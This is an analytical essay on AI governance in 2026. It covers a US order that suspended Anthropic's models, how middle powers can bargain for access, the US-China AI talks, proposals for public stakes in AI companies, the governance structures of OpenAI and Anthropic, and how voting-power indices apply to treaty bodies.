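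The government cited national security but didn't explain the specific concern in its letter. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. The company thought the problem was too minor to justify recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but objected that this order hadn't come through a transparent legal process.

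On 30 June, Anthropic announced that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls and that the company would begin restoring access the next day, in a post quoted in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The interruption had lasted 19 days. *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that a group of US organisations had already regained access to Mythos under a separate government approval.

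The fifteen partner countries had an arrangement with Anthropic, but the order came from the US government, which could override it. A country could lose access without having done anything wrong. Access resumed after the company and US officials worked for two weeks to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, as Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick put it in a post reported by Bove (2026). A foreign government that wants reliable access therefore needs a promise from Washington as well as a contract with the company.

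The damage from a cut-off depends on the user's alternatives. Suppose a health ministry gets a benefit of 10 a day from Fable and could get 8 a day from another model. If it lost Fable for 19 days, it would lose 38 in benefits, or 190 if it had no alternative. Many of Anthropic's customers were probably closer to the first case in June, because they could still use its older models. The loss would grow if the gap between the best models and the others widened, or if a ministry built services that were hard to move to another system.

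Other countries may also lose access because of a dispute between the two leading powers. In November 2026, the United States began requiring licences for shipments of advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, a reposted news report. The aim was to stop Chinese companies from using American chips in foreign data centres. Companies headquartered in the United States were exempt.

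### How could these countries improve their position?

Much of the advice is for middle powers, which have significant economies or technical skills but can't match the United States or China in AI. In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) argue that the best strategy depends on how fast the most advanced AI improves and on the "frontier premium". This premium is the gap between the best systems and cheaper alternatives, such as open-source models.

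These two variables give four scenarios. In "Chokepoint World", progress is fast and the gap is large, and the United States has both the means and the motive to restrict its best systems. "Tiered Access", "Transform or Die" and "Adopt for Advantage" cover the other combinations. When the gap is small, a guarantee of access to the best model has little value, because a country can use something almost as good. The guarantee may be very valuable in Chokepoint World, but the United States would also be least willing to give it there.

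ECFR thinks middle powers' first priority should be guaranteed access to frontier models. They could get it through a special relationship with the United States or China, but ECFR warns that the stronger partner could exploit their dependence. For example, it says the United States used its technological lead to demand trade and regulatory concessions from Britain.

**Pooling development.** ECFR considers homegrown models more secure but too expensive for most countries to build alone. The United States and China host about 90% of the world's supercomputing capacity, and in 2024 they released 73 cutting-edge models, compared with 13 from all other countries. ECFR proposes a club whose members would share research costs, data and computing power. The European Union (EU), for instance, could open its planned AI Gigafactories (large computing centres) to partners that contribute money and share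 their own facilities in return. A member cut off by another could then withhold its own resources in response.

The club would still have to catch up, or find a cheaper route to advanced AI. ECFR suggests betting on new approaches, such as AI for robots, in case current methods reach their limits. If current methods keep improving but still need enormous amounts of computing power, the club could spend heavily and remain behind. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) sets a more modest goal. It accepts that no middle power can match the United States or China on its own, but argues that middle powers can preserve meaningful technological agency by working together.

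A country can also refuse to let a company sell unsafe AI to its citizens. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) argues that every country should exclude companies that can't meet basic safety requirements. Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against a race to superintelligence.

Requiring independent tests as a condition of market access works better when countries act together. Suppose a developer earns $4 million in a country that demands tests costing $10 million. It would leave rather than do the tests. If three such countries required the same tests, leaving would mean losing $12 million, so it would do them. But the three countries have to be prepared to go without the model, which may be hard for a government that has asked for wider access.

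In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, Matthias Spielkamp of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch criticises the UN call because a global agreement would take years to negotiate. He wants the EU and the United States to enforce existing European laws and laws against hacking, with prison sentences or fines in the billions.

Winter-Levy and colleagues favour finding a position in the AI supply chain that the leaders can't easily replace. They consider this valuable in almost every scenario, and most valuable when AI threatens middle powers the most. They cite Taiwan's investment in semiconductors in the early 1980s as a bet that paid off. Taiwan's case also shows that such a position can take decades to build, and a country that starts now may not have that long.

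### The case that they lack leverage

In *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026), Gideon Rachman says smaller nations are already "dangerously dependent" and expects American and Chinese dominance of AI to make this worse. The chip rules support his view. A country that needs American chips for its data centres can't easily threaten to keep American models out, because the United States could threaten to cut off the chips.

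Some of these countries also have more leverage than others. Winter-Levy and colleagues distinguish middle powers that are deeply embedded in the supply chain from those that are mainly exposed to the effects of AI. Countries with important suppliers may prefer to make their own deals with Washington rather than use their influence on behalf of everyone else. India belongs to Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on technology and supply chains. India, Japan, South Korea and Britain did not join the UN call.

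Before the New Delhi summit, ECFR warned that most middle powers weren't interested in working together on AI governance, citing light regulation in Japan and India. The September call weakens that claim, since 20 countries asked for common standards, but Japan and India did not join it, which is consistent with ECFR's view.

Even a united group of countries could be refused. At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in November, US President Donald Trump said that the United States opposed any form of "globalist" regulation of AI and would not allow it, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*.

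The Tribune is more hopeful, arguing that the United States and China are competing for foreign markets, which may stop them from colluding and give countries such as India some influence. This is plausible for a market the size of India's. A small country with no important suppliers has much less to offer the two powers, and would probably need to join a larger group to get anything beyond what they already want to sell.

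### A dialogue for two

While other countries were asking for a global institution, the United States and China were setting up their own forum. They held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of a round of trade talks, according to China's commerce ministry, quoted in the state media report *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026). Discussing AI and tariffs in the same talks makes it easier to trade concessions on one for concessions on the other. Countries outside the talks can't offer anything in that exchange, even if it affects them.

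Later that month, Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Washington. They agreed to create a channel for dealing with AI incidents and to continue the talks in what the White House called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The dialogue would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Trump made clear that he didn't intend to share the technology, because he believed the United States was at least a year ahead. "I'm not looking to open it up," he said, as quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

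On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The main reported result was an agreement, according to Bessent, that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions.

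That account comes from an interview. The Chinese news agency Xinhua, as cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported only that Xi had urged cooperation to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, the Chinese government promised more cooperation on AI in its summary, but neither side announced a major breakthrough. The meetings have produced a channel, plans to exchange testing methods and a broad understanding about military AI, but no known limits on what either country may build.

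Other countries may still benefit if Washington and Beijing are less likely to misread each other. But they have no right to receive the warnings or to help decide what counts as an incident. The Tribune argues that India should help define "incident" and "capability threshold" before the two powers settle the terms. A country that joins later may have to accept definitions that leave out the risks it cares about most.

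### What governments have paid for

Governments gave up little by signing the UN call. They asked companies to accept tests and the UN to explore an institution, but they didn't commit money to that institution or promise to keep untested models out of their own markets. Either commitment would be stronger evidence that they want a say, because they would have to give something up.

European governments have committed more to building their own capacity. According to ECFR, the EU's Gigafactories initiative will invest €20 billion in centres with up to 100,000 advanced chips each. France and Germany have announced a joint initiative to attract public and private money for AI research. These commitments suggest that European governments care about more than a share of the income. They don't show whether governments mainly want growth, security or control, since a domestic model could provide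 all three.

Such spending can also improve the terms of a later deal. In the earlier example of a leader and a follower dividing an income of 100, if the follower raises what it can get alone from 10 to 20, its share rises from 30 to 35. The investment is worth 5 to the follower if the two reach an agreement, and 10 if they don't. A government that expects to lose access to American models should therefore be willing to spend more on its own models than one that trusts the United States to keep supplying them.

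## How do governments and AI companies divide ownership and votes?

A government with AI companies on its territory can tax, license and regulate them, so it has more ways to get income or control than most countries that signed the UN call. The United States has tried several of these. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, counted federal stakes in 41 companies during Trump's second term, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Two existing deals and two proposals combine income and control in very different ways.

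| Arrangement | Income for the public | Say in the company's decisions | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel stake | 9.9% of the shares when bought | No board seat, and a promise to vote with the board on most matters | In force since August 2025 |
| U.S. Steel golden share | None | A veto over plant closures and some other decisions | In force since June 2025 |
| Sanders's AI wealth fund bill | Half of the shares, with 5% of the fund's value available for spending each year | Half of the votes in each class of shares | In a Senate committee |
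| OpenAI's reported offer | 5% of the shares | No voting terms reported | No agreement announced |

### Intel and U.S. Steel

In August 2025, Intel (2025) announced that the US government would buy 433.3 million of its shares at $20.47 each, about $8.9 billion in total. The government got no board seat and no special right to information. A year later, Intel offered new shares at $95, according to the filings service Boardroom Alpha (2026). At that price the government's shares were worth about $41 billion, so its income right had gained about $32 billion on paper.

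The government also promised to vote with Intel's board, with limited exceptions, which makes the board harder to outvote. If all shares are voted, opponents need about 55.5% of the shares the government doesn't own to defeat a board proposal. According to TechRepublic's *US Government Secures 10% Stake in Intel in an Unprecedented Deal*, Intel acknowledged in a filing that the government's stake reduces other shareholders' voting rights.

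One part of the deal gives the government some control without a vote. The government can buy about 240 million more Intel shares at $20 each, but only if Intel gives up majority control of its chip factories. With the shares at $95, the government would pay about $18 billion less than they were worth, at the other shareholders' expense. Unlike a veto, this right wouldn't stop Intel from giving up majority control, but it would make doing so expensive.

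The U.S. Steel deal gives the government control directly. When the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in 2025, the government received a golden share, a special share that carries a veto over specified decisions and little or no income. That September, U.S. Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, after the administration threatened to use the veto. The government could do this without any right to the company's profits, but only because the veto covered that decision.

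A government can influence a company without either kind of right. CBS News reports that Trump called for the resignation of Intel's chief executive days before announcing the deal. In November 2026, the chip designer Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive less than two weeks after removing him over alleged misconduct. CBS News describes the White House as instrumental in his return, although the government held no stake in Nvidia. According to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’*, the government already received a share of the proceeds from certain AI chip sales to China as a condition of the export licences. "Passive" ownership is therefore a poor guide to a government's influence over a company that needs its permission to export.

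### OpenAI's offer of 5%

In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund in a policy paper, which it introduced on its website in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). The company describes the paper's ideas as "early and exploratory". In the passage quoted by Futurism, governments and AI companies would work out together how to provide the fund's first assets. The fund could then invest in AI companies and other firms that use AI, and pay the returns directly to citizens. The passage doesn't specify who would vote the fund's shares.

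Spreading the fund's investments across AI companies makes citizens' income less dependent on any one company. It also gives the fund a smaller share of the votes in each, so it better suits a public that wants income than one that wants control.

In July, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was discussing a 5% stake for the US government. The news site SAN valued the stake at nearly $43 billion and said that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wanted other leading AI developers to contribute the same percentage. OpenAI would donate the shares, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI proposes handing over up to 5% stake to US government*. The parties had not agreed on final terms, and creating a fund for the shares would probably require an act of Congress.

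None of these reports includes voting terms. When TIME later asked Trump about stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he said "I might" and pointed to the Intel deal, according to the cryptocurrency site CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. If he copied that deal, the public would get a right to income, and OpenAI's management would gain a shareholder that reliably supported it.

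The income would also be small at first. If the fund paid out 5% of a $43 billion stake each year, every American would get about $6 a year. The blog post *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success* argues that the offer either relies on hype or falls far short of covering the damage AI may do. Contributions from other companies would raise the payment, but in July no other company had said publicly whether it would take part.

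### Sanders's bill

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont wants the public to have both income and control. His *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would require companies to pay a tax in newly issued stock. The tax would apply to companies that earn more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI chips and other computing equipment, advanced robotics, or models trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. Companies with other businesses would have to separate them from their AI business within 90 days.

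The fund would receive newly issued shares, so a company with 100 shares would issue another 100 to the fund, as American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains. An investor who owned 10% of the company would then own 5%. The fund would receive half of every class of shares, so founders couldn't keep control by holding a special class with extra votes.

A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would vote the shares and put its representatives on company boards. The president would nominate the commissioners from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to one party, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance. The commissioners would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability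 and financial solvency. Their representatives could pursue these goals even if that reduced a company's profits, and other shareholders couldn't sue them for doing so.

Each year, Congress could spend 5% of the fund's average market value, less running costs, on direct payments and on services such as health care and housing. Sanders's press release, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, estimates the fund would be worth $7 trillion. A 5% distribution would be $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 per person. But the bill only authorises this spending, so Congress would still have to approve the money.

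It is also unclear where the cash would come from. Munis (2026), in *'Make AI work for ordinary people'*, points out that OpenAI and Anthropic, among others, aren't profitable. Because the fund would own half of each company, it would receive $350 billion a year only if the companies paid $700 billion in dividends. The fund could instead sell shares, which the bill doesn't require, but it would lose votes. If it sold 5% of its shares every year, its stake would fall from 50% to about 30% after ten years.

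Sanders introduced the bill on 18 June 2026, and it went to the Senate Finance Committee. It had one sponsor in the summer, according to BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026). Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. The Democrats won Congress in November, but the bill lapses when the new Congress begins in January 2027. Sanders would then have to reintroduce it, and Trump could veto it.

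### What can half of the votes decide?

The bill requires the commission to elect as many directors as its shares allow. That number depends on each company's voting rules and on how many other shareholders vote, so the bill doesn't guarantee the government the "equal representation" on each board that Sanders promised in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*.

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where the candidates with the most votes normally win seats on the board. Suppose the fund has 100 votes and private shareholders have 100. If all the private shareholders back the same candidates, every contest is a tie and the existing directors stay. If the holders of ten private shares don't vote, the fund wins every seat by 100 votes to 90. With half of the shares, the fund could therefore elect none of the directors or all of them. Cumulative voting,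 which lets shareholders concentrate their votes on a few candidates, would make an even split of the seats more likely, but companies don't have to use it.

Mergers and changes to the company's charter normally need more than half of all the shares, including those that don't vote. The fund could block these decisions alone but would need at least one more share to approve them. (How much influence a given number of votes carries is a question for voting-power measures, which also take account of how the other votes are divided.)

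Shareholders don't normally vote on training runs or model releases. The board is responsible for running the company and leaves most decisions to executives. A right to block works much better against new decisions than against work already under way. If the fund had four of eight directors, for example, they could block a new data centre that needed the board's approval, but they couldn't order the executives to halt a training run the board had already approved, because that would take a fifth vote.

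In some cases the fund would get more than half of a company's shares. If the fund held 100 shares and the company bought back ten of its 100 private shares, the fund would have 100 of the remaining 190, or 52.6%. The bill does not require the fund to give any back. The penalty for underpaying the tax uses 60% instead of 50%, which would also give the fund a majority, so a company that tried to keep some of its stock could lose control.

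The fund would also have trouble slowing the whole industry. The commission couldn't use its votes in competing companies in a way that coordinates how they compete. If it made OpenAI and Anthropic delay their next models together, either company's other shareholders could argue that the commission had broken this rule. If it delayed only one, the other would gain an advantage.

A law can bind all the companies at once. In September 2026, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced AI development until a new federal department had set safety rules (Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). Advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment. The bill would give the government no shares, but far more control over frontier AI than half the votes would. A foreign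 government can't pass such a law for American companies, so it has more reason to bargain for votes or vetoes.

### Should the public own AI companies?

Sanders argues for public ownership by saying that the public should share in the wealth AI creates because companies built it on humanity's collective knowledge, including books, code, images and conversations. This argument supports a right to income. His separate argument for control is that a few billionaires should not decide the future of a technology that will affect everyone.

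Both arguments apply to people outside the United States, who also wrote the books and will live with the results. The bill would give them neither income nor votes. Within the United States, the bill would make the companies more accountable to elected politicians. Whether this makes AI more legitimate depends partly on how much people trust those politicians to choose good commissioners.

The argument for income is easier to accept if AI reduces the value of work. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* argues that wealth will go mostly to those who "own the robots", so more people need to own part of the AI economy. Sanders adds that the public can't lose money on shares it gets for free. But many Americans already own shares in some of these companies through pension funds, whose stakes would be halved.

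Critics object most strongly to the government regulating companies it partly owns. Leddy, in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, quotes Cato's Tad DeHaven, who points out that the government already buys from AI companies, taxes them, investigates them and can prosecute them. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, warns that ownership would also give the government an incentive to keep them from failing. The bill forbids the commission to use the fund's money for bailouts, but Congress could still rescue a company with other money, and regulators could be lenient with it.

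If a safety rule cut the companies' value by 2%, the fund would lose $140 billion on Sanders's estimate, and the annual payment would fall by about $20 per person. Voters might accept that for better safety, but a government trying to balance its budget might find it harder to ignore $7 billion a year in lost distributions. The government's conflict of interest would be much weaker with a 5% stake, and weaker still if the public received its income from a tax on all companies.

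Investors would have reason to leave, or to lend money instead of buying shares. Whenever a company issued new shares to investors or employees, it would have to give the fund an equal number, even though Sanders calls the tax "one-time". Suppose a company is worth 200, half of it owned by the fund, and needs 20 for a new project. New investors pay 20 for shares worth 20, and the fund gets the same number of shares for free. If the project adds only 20 to the company's value, the original private owners' stake falls from 100 to 90. The project has to add 40 for them to break even. Frontier developers raise money often, so this rule could stop many projects from going ahead. The bill has rules against moving offshore to avoid the tax, but they don't stop investors from backing foreign companies.

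Politicians could also use control over the companies for purposes unrelated to AI. American Action Forum worries that suppliers would compete for good relations with the White House, and that private directors would change their votes to avoid retaliation. The commission would have to publish its votes every quarter, which would reveal some of this influence. It wouldn't reveal a president's phone call to a chief executive, but the Intel and Nvidia cases suggest that presidents can make those calls anyway.

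### Who controls OpenAI and Anthropic?

AI companies already separate income from control among their own investors. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new company, OpenAI Group. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. OpenAI Group is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must also consider a stated public purpose.

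The OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI Group but can appoint and remove all of its directors. A government with 5% of OpenAI's ordinary shares therefore could not elect a director, even if those shares came with full voting rights. The Foundation's safety committee can also halt the release of a model.

At the time of the restructuring, almost all of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. If the Foundation had overruled the company's board, its directors would mostly have been reversing their own decisions.

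OpenAI's nonprofit had tried to use its control once before, in November 2023, when its board dismissed Altman. Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars but had no seat on the board, offered jobs to him and to any employees who wanted to follow. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. The directors had the right to dismiss him but did not have enough support from the employees and the investor that the company depended on.

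Under the October 2025 agreement, Microsoft kept the right to use OpenAI's models and products until 2032. It would also keep receiving a share of OpenAI's revenue until OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. An independent panel would have to verify any claim by OpenAI to have achieved AGI. This protected Microsoft, which didn't run OpenAI, because OpenAI could otherwise have ended the payments by making that claim.

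Anthropic gives control to people with no financial stake in it. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust holds Class T shares, which let the trustees elect some of the company's directors. Anthropic designed this power to grow in stages until the trustees could choose a majority of the board. By contrast, Google owned about 14% of Anthropic in early 2025 but had no votes and no board seats.

The Trust has chosen directors including the software executive Jay Kreps in 2024 and Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings in 2025. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the directors it chose have made Anthropic more cautious, because board votes are private. A large enough majority of Anthropic's voting shareholders can change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent, so they could take back control.

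Sanders's bill could weaken the Trust as well. The public fund would receive half of every class of stock, apparently including Class T. The commission and the trustees would then have equal votes in electing the directors whom the trustees now choose alone, so neither could elect a director without the other's agreement.

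## How much influence does a vote or a veto carry?

A party that accepts votes instead of money needs to know how often those votes will change a decision. Its share of the votes can be a poor guide. In some treaty bodies, a member with 49% of the votes would have no more influence than a member with 1%.

### Counting the votes that matter

In a weighted voting game, each member has a fixed number of votes, called its weight, and a proposal passes if the votes in favour reach a threshold, called the quota. A winning coalition is any group of members whose votes reach the quota. A member is critical to a winning coalition if the coalition would fall short of the quota without that member's votes.

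Suppose a leader has 50 votes, a follower has 49 and a small state has 1, with a quota of 51. Three coalitions can then win.

| Winning coalition | Votes | Critical members |
|---|---|---|
| Leader and follower | 99 | Leader, follower |
| Leader and small state | 51 | Leader, small state |
| All three | 100 | Leader |

The leader is critical three times and the others once each. The Banzhaf index divides each member's count by the total of five, which gives the leader 60% of the power and the other two 20% each. The follower's 49 votes give it no more power than the small state's single vote, because either of them can complete a majority with the leader, and together they have only 50 votes, one short of a majority.

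The Shapley–Shubik index instead measures how often each member's votes bring a coalition to the quota when members join one at a time, counting every possible order. Three members can join in six orders. In the two orders where the leader joins first, the second member completes the majority, once the follower and once the small state. In the other four orders, the leader completes it. The leader therefore has two-thirds of the power and the others have one-sixth each.

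Felsenthal and Machover (2003) argue in *A Priori Voting Power* that the Shapley–Shubik index estimates a member's share of a fixed prize that the winners divide among themselves, such as AI profits, while the Banzhaf index measures a member's influence over whether a proposal passes. The Banzhaf index fits a vote on a training run better, because the run affects every member, including those who voted against it.

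The Banzhaf index comes from an older measure by Lionel Penrose, the probability that a member's vote decides the result if everyone votes yes or no at random. In the example, this probability is 3/4 for the leader and 1/4 for each of the others.

Penrose's measure also gives a price for a vote. Suppose the follower gains 10 if a proposal passes, loses 10 if it fails, and doesn't know how the others will vote. If it votes yes, the proposal passes half the time, so its expected payoff is 0. If it sells its vote to someone who votes at random, the proposal passes three times in eight, and its expected payoff is −2.5. If it sells to an opponent of the proposal, its expected payoff is −5. The follower should therefore ask for at least 2.5 from the random voter and 5 from the opponent. A small state with the same stakes should ask for the same amounts.

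### Votes that never count

Luxembourg's vote could never change the result under the main voting rule of the European Economic Community, a forerunner of the European Union. From 1958 to 1972, Germany, France and Italy had four votes each in the Council of Ministers, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A proposal needed 12 of the 17 votes. Luxembourg could make a difference only if the other members cast exactly 11 votes in favour, which was impossible because each of them had an even number of votes.

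In 1973, three new members joined and the Council changed its weights. Luxembourg's share of the votes fell from 5.9% to 3.4%, but its voting power rose above zero for the first time under this rule.

Luxembourg's vote could still matter in some decisions before then. *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* (2018) points out that 12 votes were enough only when the Council acted on a proposal from the European Commission, the EEC's executive body. In other weighted votes, four of the six states also had to agree. Germany, France and Italy had 12 votes between them but still needed a fourth state, which could be Luxembourg.

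Luxembourg could also gain by voting with its neighbours. Suppose Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg first settled their position by a majority among themselves, then cast their five votes together. Luxembourg's chance of deciding the result would rise from 0 to 3/16, while Belgium and the Netherlands would each keep the 3/16 they had when voting separately. Small countries in an AI treaty might gain more from an alliance than from an extra vote each.

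Under simple majority rule, a member with more than half of the votes leaves everyone else with no voting power. If the leader has 51 of 100 votes, it can pass or block anything alone, whether the other 49 votes belong to one state or to 49. A follower that negotiates its stake up from 10% to 49% gains a right to more of the income, but no more control over majority decisions.

The power of a member with exactly half the votes depends on how the other half is divided. Suppose Sanders's AI wealth fund has 50 of a company's 100 votes and needs 51 to approve a merger. If one investor holds the other 50, the fund needs that investor's agreement. If 50 investors hold one vote each and vote independently at random, at least one of them will almost certainly side with the fund.

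### How the rules change voting power

Supermajority rules can give a veto to a member with a modest share of the votes. In the IMF, each member's number of votes depends mainly on its financial contribution. According to the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, major policy decisions need 85% of the votes, and the United States has 16.49%. The other members together have only 83.51%, so the United States can block these decisions alone.

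No other country can block a decision alone. Japan has the second-largest share, 6.14%, so a proposal that only Japan opposes still gets 93.86% of the vote. Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa together have 14.15%, just short of a joint veto. Germany, France, Italy, Spain and the Netherlands have 16.04%, so they could block a decision if they voted together.

Petróczy (2025), in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*, calculated the Banzhaf index for all 191 IMF members. When a decision needs half of the votes, the United States has 23.26% of the power, well above its share of the votes. When it needs 85%, the United States has only 2.91%, the same as Japan, China and Germany.

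The second result seems odd because only the United States has a veto, but it follows from the assumption that members vote at random. Few proposals would then reach 85%, and those that did would usually pass so narrowly that losing any large member would defeat them. In practice, a proposal with broad support can pass without Japan but not without the United States. Felsenthal and Machover also warn against comparing Banzhaf indices across different rules, because the index measures only members' relative power under one rule. The fall from 23.26% to 2.91% therefore doesn't mean that the United States has lost most of its influence.

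Higher thresholds make it harder to decide anything. Petróczy found that a quota of 58% would bring the United States' index to 16.94%, close to its share of the votes. But only about 26% of possible coalitions could then pass a decision, compared with about half under simple majority rule.

Some bodies require separate majorities from different groups of members. The Multilateral Fund pays for developing countries to comply with the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to protect the ozone layer. Seven developing countries and seven other countries sit on the committee that runs the fund. Under UNEP rules, the committee tries to reach a consensus first. If it fails, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes cast, including a majority within each group. UNEP's *Executive Committee* presents this as a way to prevent either donors or recipients from dominating the fund.

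If all 14 members vote, a proposal needs at least ten votes, with at least four from each group. Seven recipients and three donors together have ten votes but can't pass a proposal without a fourth donor. Four recipients can likewise block anything the donors want, even though recipients don't provide the money. Countries that receive an income therefore keep some influence over how the fund pays it. The IMF's rules protect that influence much less, because they give the most votes to the members that contribute the most.

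The thresholds of a double majority also affect how easily it can be reached. Decisions in the EU Council now need the support of a minimum number of states that together represent a minimum share of the population. *Voting Power in the Council of the European Union* (2026) found that 13.2% of possible coalitions can pass a decision. Different thresholds could raise this to 20.8% without changing any country's Shapley–Shubik index by more than 3.5% of its current value. Negotiators could therefore make it easier for a treaty body to act while leaving the balance of voting power between its members almost unchanged.

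Unanimity gives every member a veto, but it doesn't give each member more influence overall. Felsenthal and Machover compare two rules for three equal members. Under majority rule, a member decides the result whenever the other two disagree, which happens half the time if they vote at random. Under unanimity, a member decides the result only when both of the others vote yes, which happens a quarter of the time. The Banzhaf index is one-third in both cases, so it doesn't reflect this difference.

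### Blocking a decision and getting one made

A member can have a lot of power to block proposals but very little to get them passed. The sociologist James Coleman measured the two separately in 1971. The power to block is the chance that a member could have changed its vote and defeated a proposal that passed. The power to initiate is the chance that it could have changed its vote and passed a proposal that failed. The table assumes random voting.

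| Member and rule | Power to block | Power to initiate |
|---|---|---|
| Leader with 50 votes, quota of 51 | 100% | 60% |
| Follower with 49 votes, or small state with 1 | 33% | 20% |
| One of three equal members, majority rule | 50% | 50% |
| One of three members, unanimity | 100% | 14% |
| One of ten members, unanimity | 100% | 0.1% |

The last figure is so low because a member of a ten-state body can rescue a failed proposal only if the other nine all supported it. Real governments don't vote at random, but even when they mostly agree, a single member often can't rescue a proposal. If each of the other nine has a 90% chance of supporting it, independently of the others, all nine will support it only 39% of the time.

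A veto protects the status quo, so its value depends on what happens when the members don't agree. Suppose an AI treaty gives both the leader and the follower a veto. If a developer needs the treaty body's permission for each training run, the follower can stop a run by voting no. If developers may train unless the body orders them to stop, the leader can veto the order, and the follower's veto can't stop the run.

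The follower has the same problem whenever the danger comes from the leader's failure to act. It can't use a veto to make the leader repair a security flaw, shut down a dangerous model or share its defences against an AI-designed virus. A veto is also less useful to a country that mainly wants access to AI, because blocking other decisions won't get it any models or chips unless it can trade its consent for them.

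Negotiators can change the default by making permissions expire. If permission to run a powerful model lasted six months, the follower could end it by refusing to renew. This would give the follower control over work already under way, but a safe and useful project would also stop if the members couldn't agree.

A country can use its veto to keep that veto. Changes to IMF members' voting shares also need 85% of the votes, so the United States can block a change that would end its veto. According to GlobalCapital's *IMF must rebalance vote shares to avoid division*, reports suggest that reapplying the formula used in 2010 would reduce the US share by about 2.5 percentage points. The share would fall to about 14%, and the United States would lose its veto. Countries should therefore check who can block later changes to voting shares in an AI treaty if they accept a small share at first and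 expect to gain more as they grow.

### What the indices leave out

The indices do not take members' preferences into account. In the example with 50, 49 and 1 votes, the small state decides the result a quarter of the time if everyone votes at random. But it never decides the result if the follower always votes with the leader, and it decides every proposal the leader supports if the follower always votes against the leader. Its actual influence could therefore be anywhere from zero to twice the value of Penrose's measure.

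They also leave out who writes the proposals. Suppose new models currently require no safety tests. The leader wants to require two months of tests, and the follower wants ten. Both must agree to any change, and each prefers whatever is closest to its own target. If only the leader can make a proposal, it proposes two months, and the follower accepts because two months is better than none. If only the follower can make a proposal, it can get almost four months, since the leader prefers anything under four to no tests. Both have a veto in either case, but the tests last nearly twice as long when the follower makes the proposal.

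Political scientists such as Geoffrey Garrett and George Tsebelis made similar objections to using the indices for the EU, where the Commission proposes most laws. Axel Moberg, who had practical experience of EU negotiations, added that governments usually negotiate until they reach a consensus, so the final vote is often a formality.

Informal influence may matter even more. Stone's *Controlling Institutions* (2011) describes how the United States influences the IMF through a back channel to its management. This channel is more useful because the member states' Executive Board is weak and leaves much of the work to the managers. In Stone's account, the formal rules apply in ordinary times, but leading states use informal power when the stakes are high. For example, the United States may press for an exception to the rules when an important country urgently needs a loan.

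Stone attributes much of this power to the United States' ability to act alone or take an issue elsewhere, which leads other members to make concessions to keep it involved. It could also pressure the G7, a group of large advanced economies, by threatening to move discussions to another group. A poor country usually has to ask the United States to intervene on its behalf, and may have to make political concessions in return. However, if the United States uses its influence too freely, the organisation loses legitimacy and becomes less useful to it.

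Informal influence can help small states too. When France began boycotting the EEC Council in 1965, Luxembourg's vote could never change the outcome under the Council's main weighted rule. But its prime minister, Pierre Werner, mediated between the members and proposed a compromise under which they would keep negotiating whenever a decision threatened a state's vital interests. His mediation helped give every member an informal veto.

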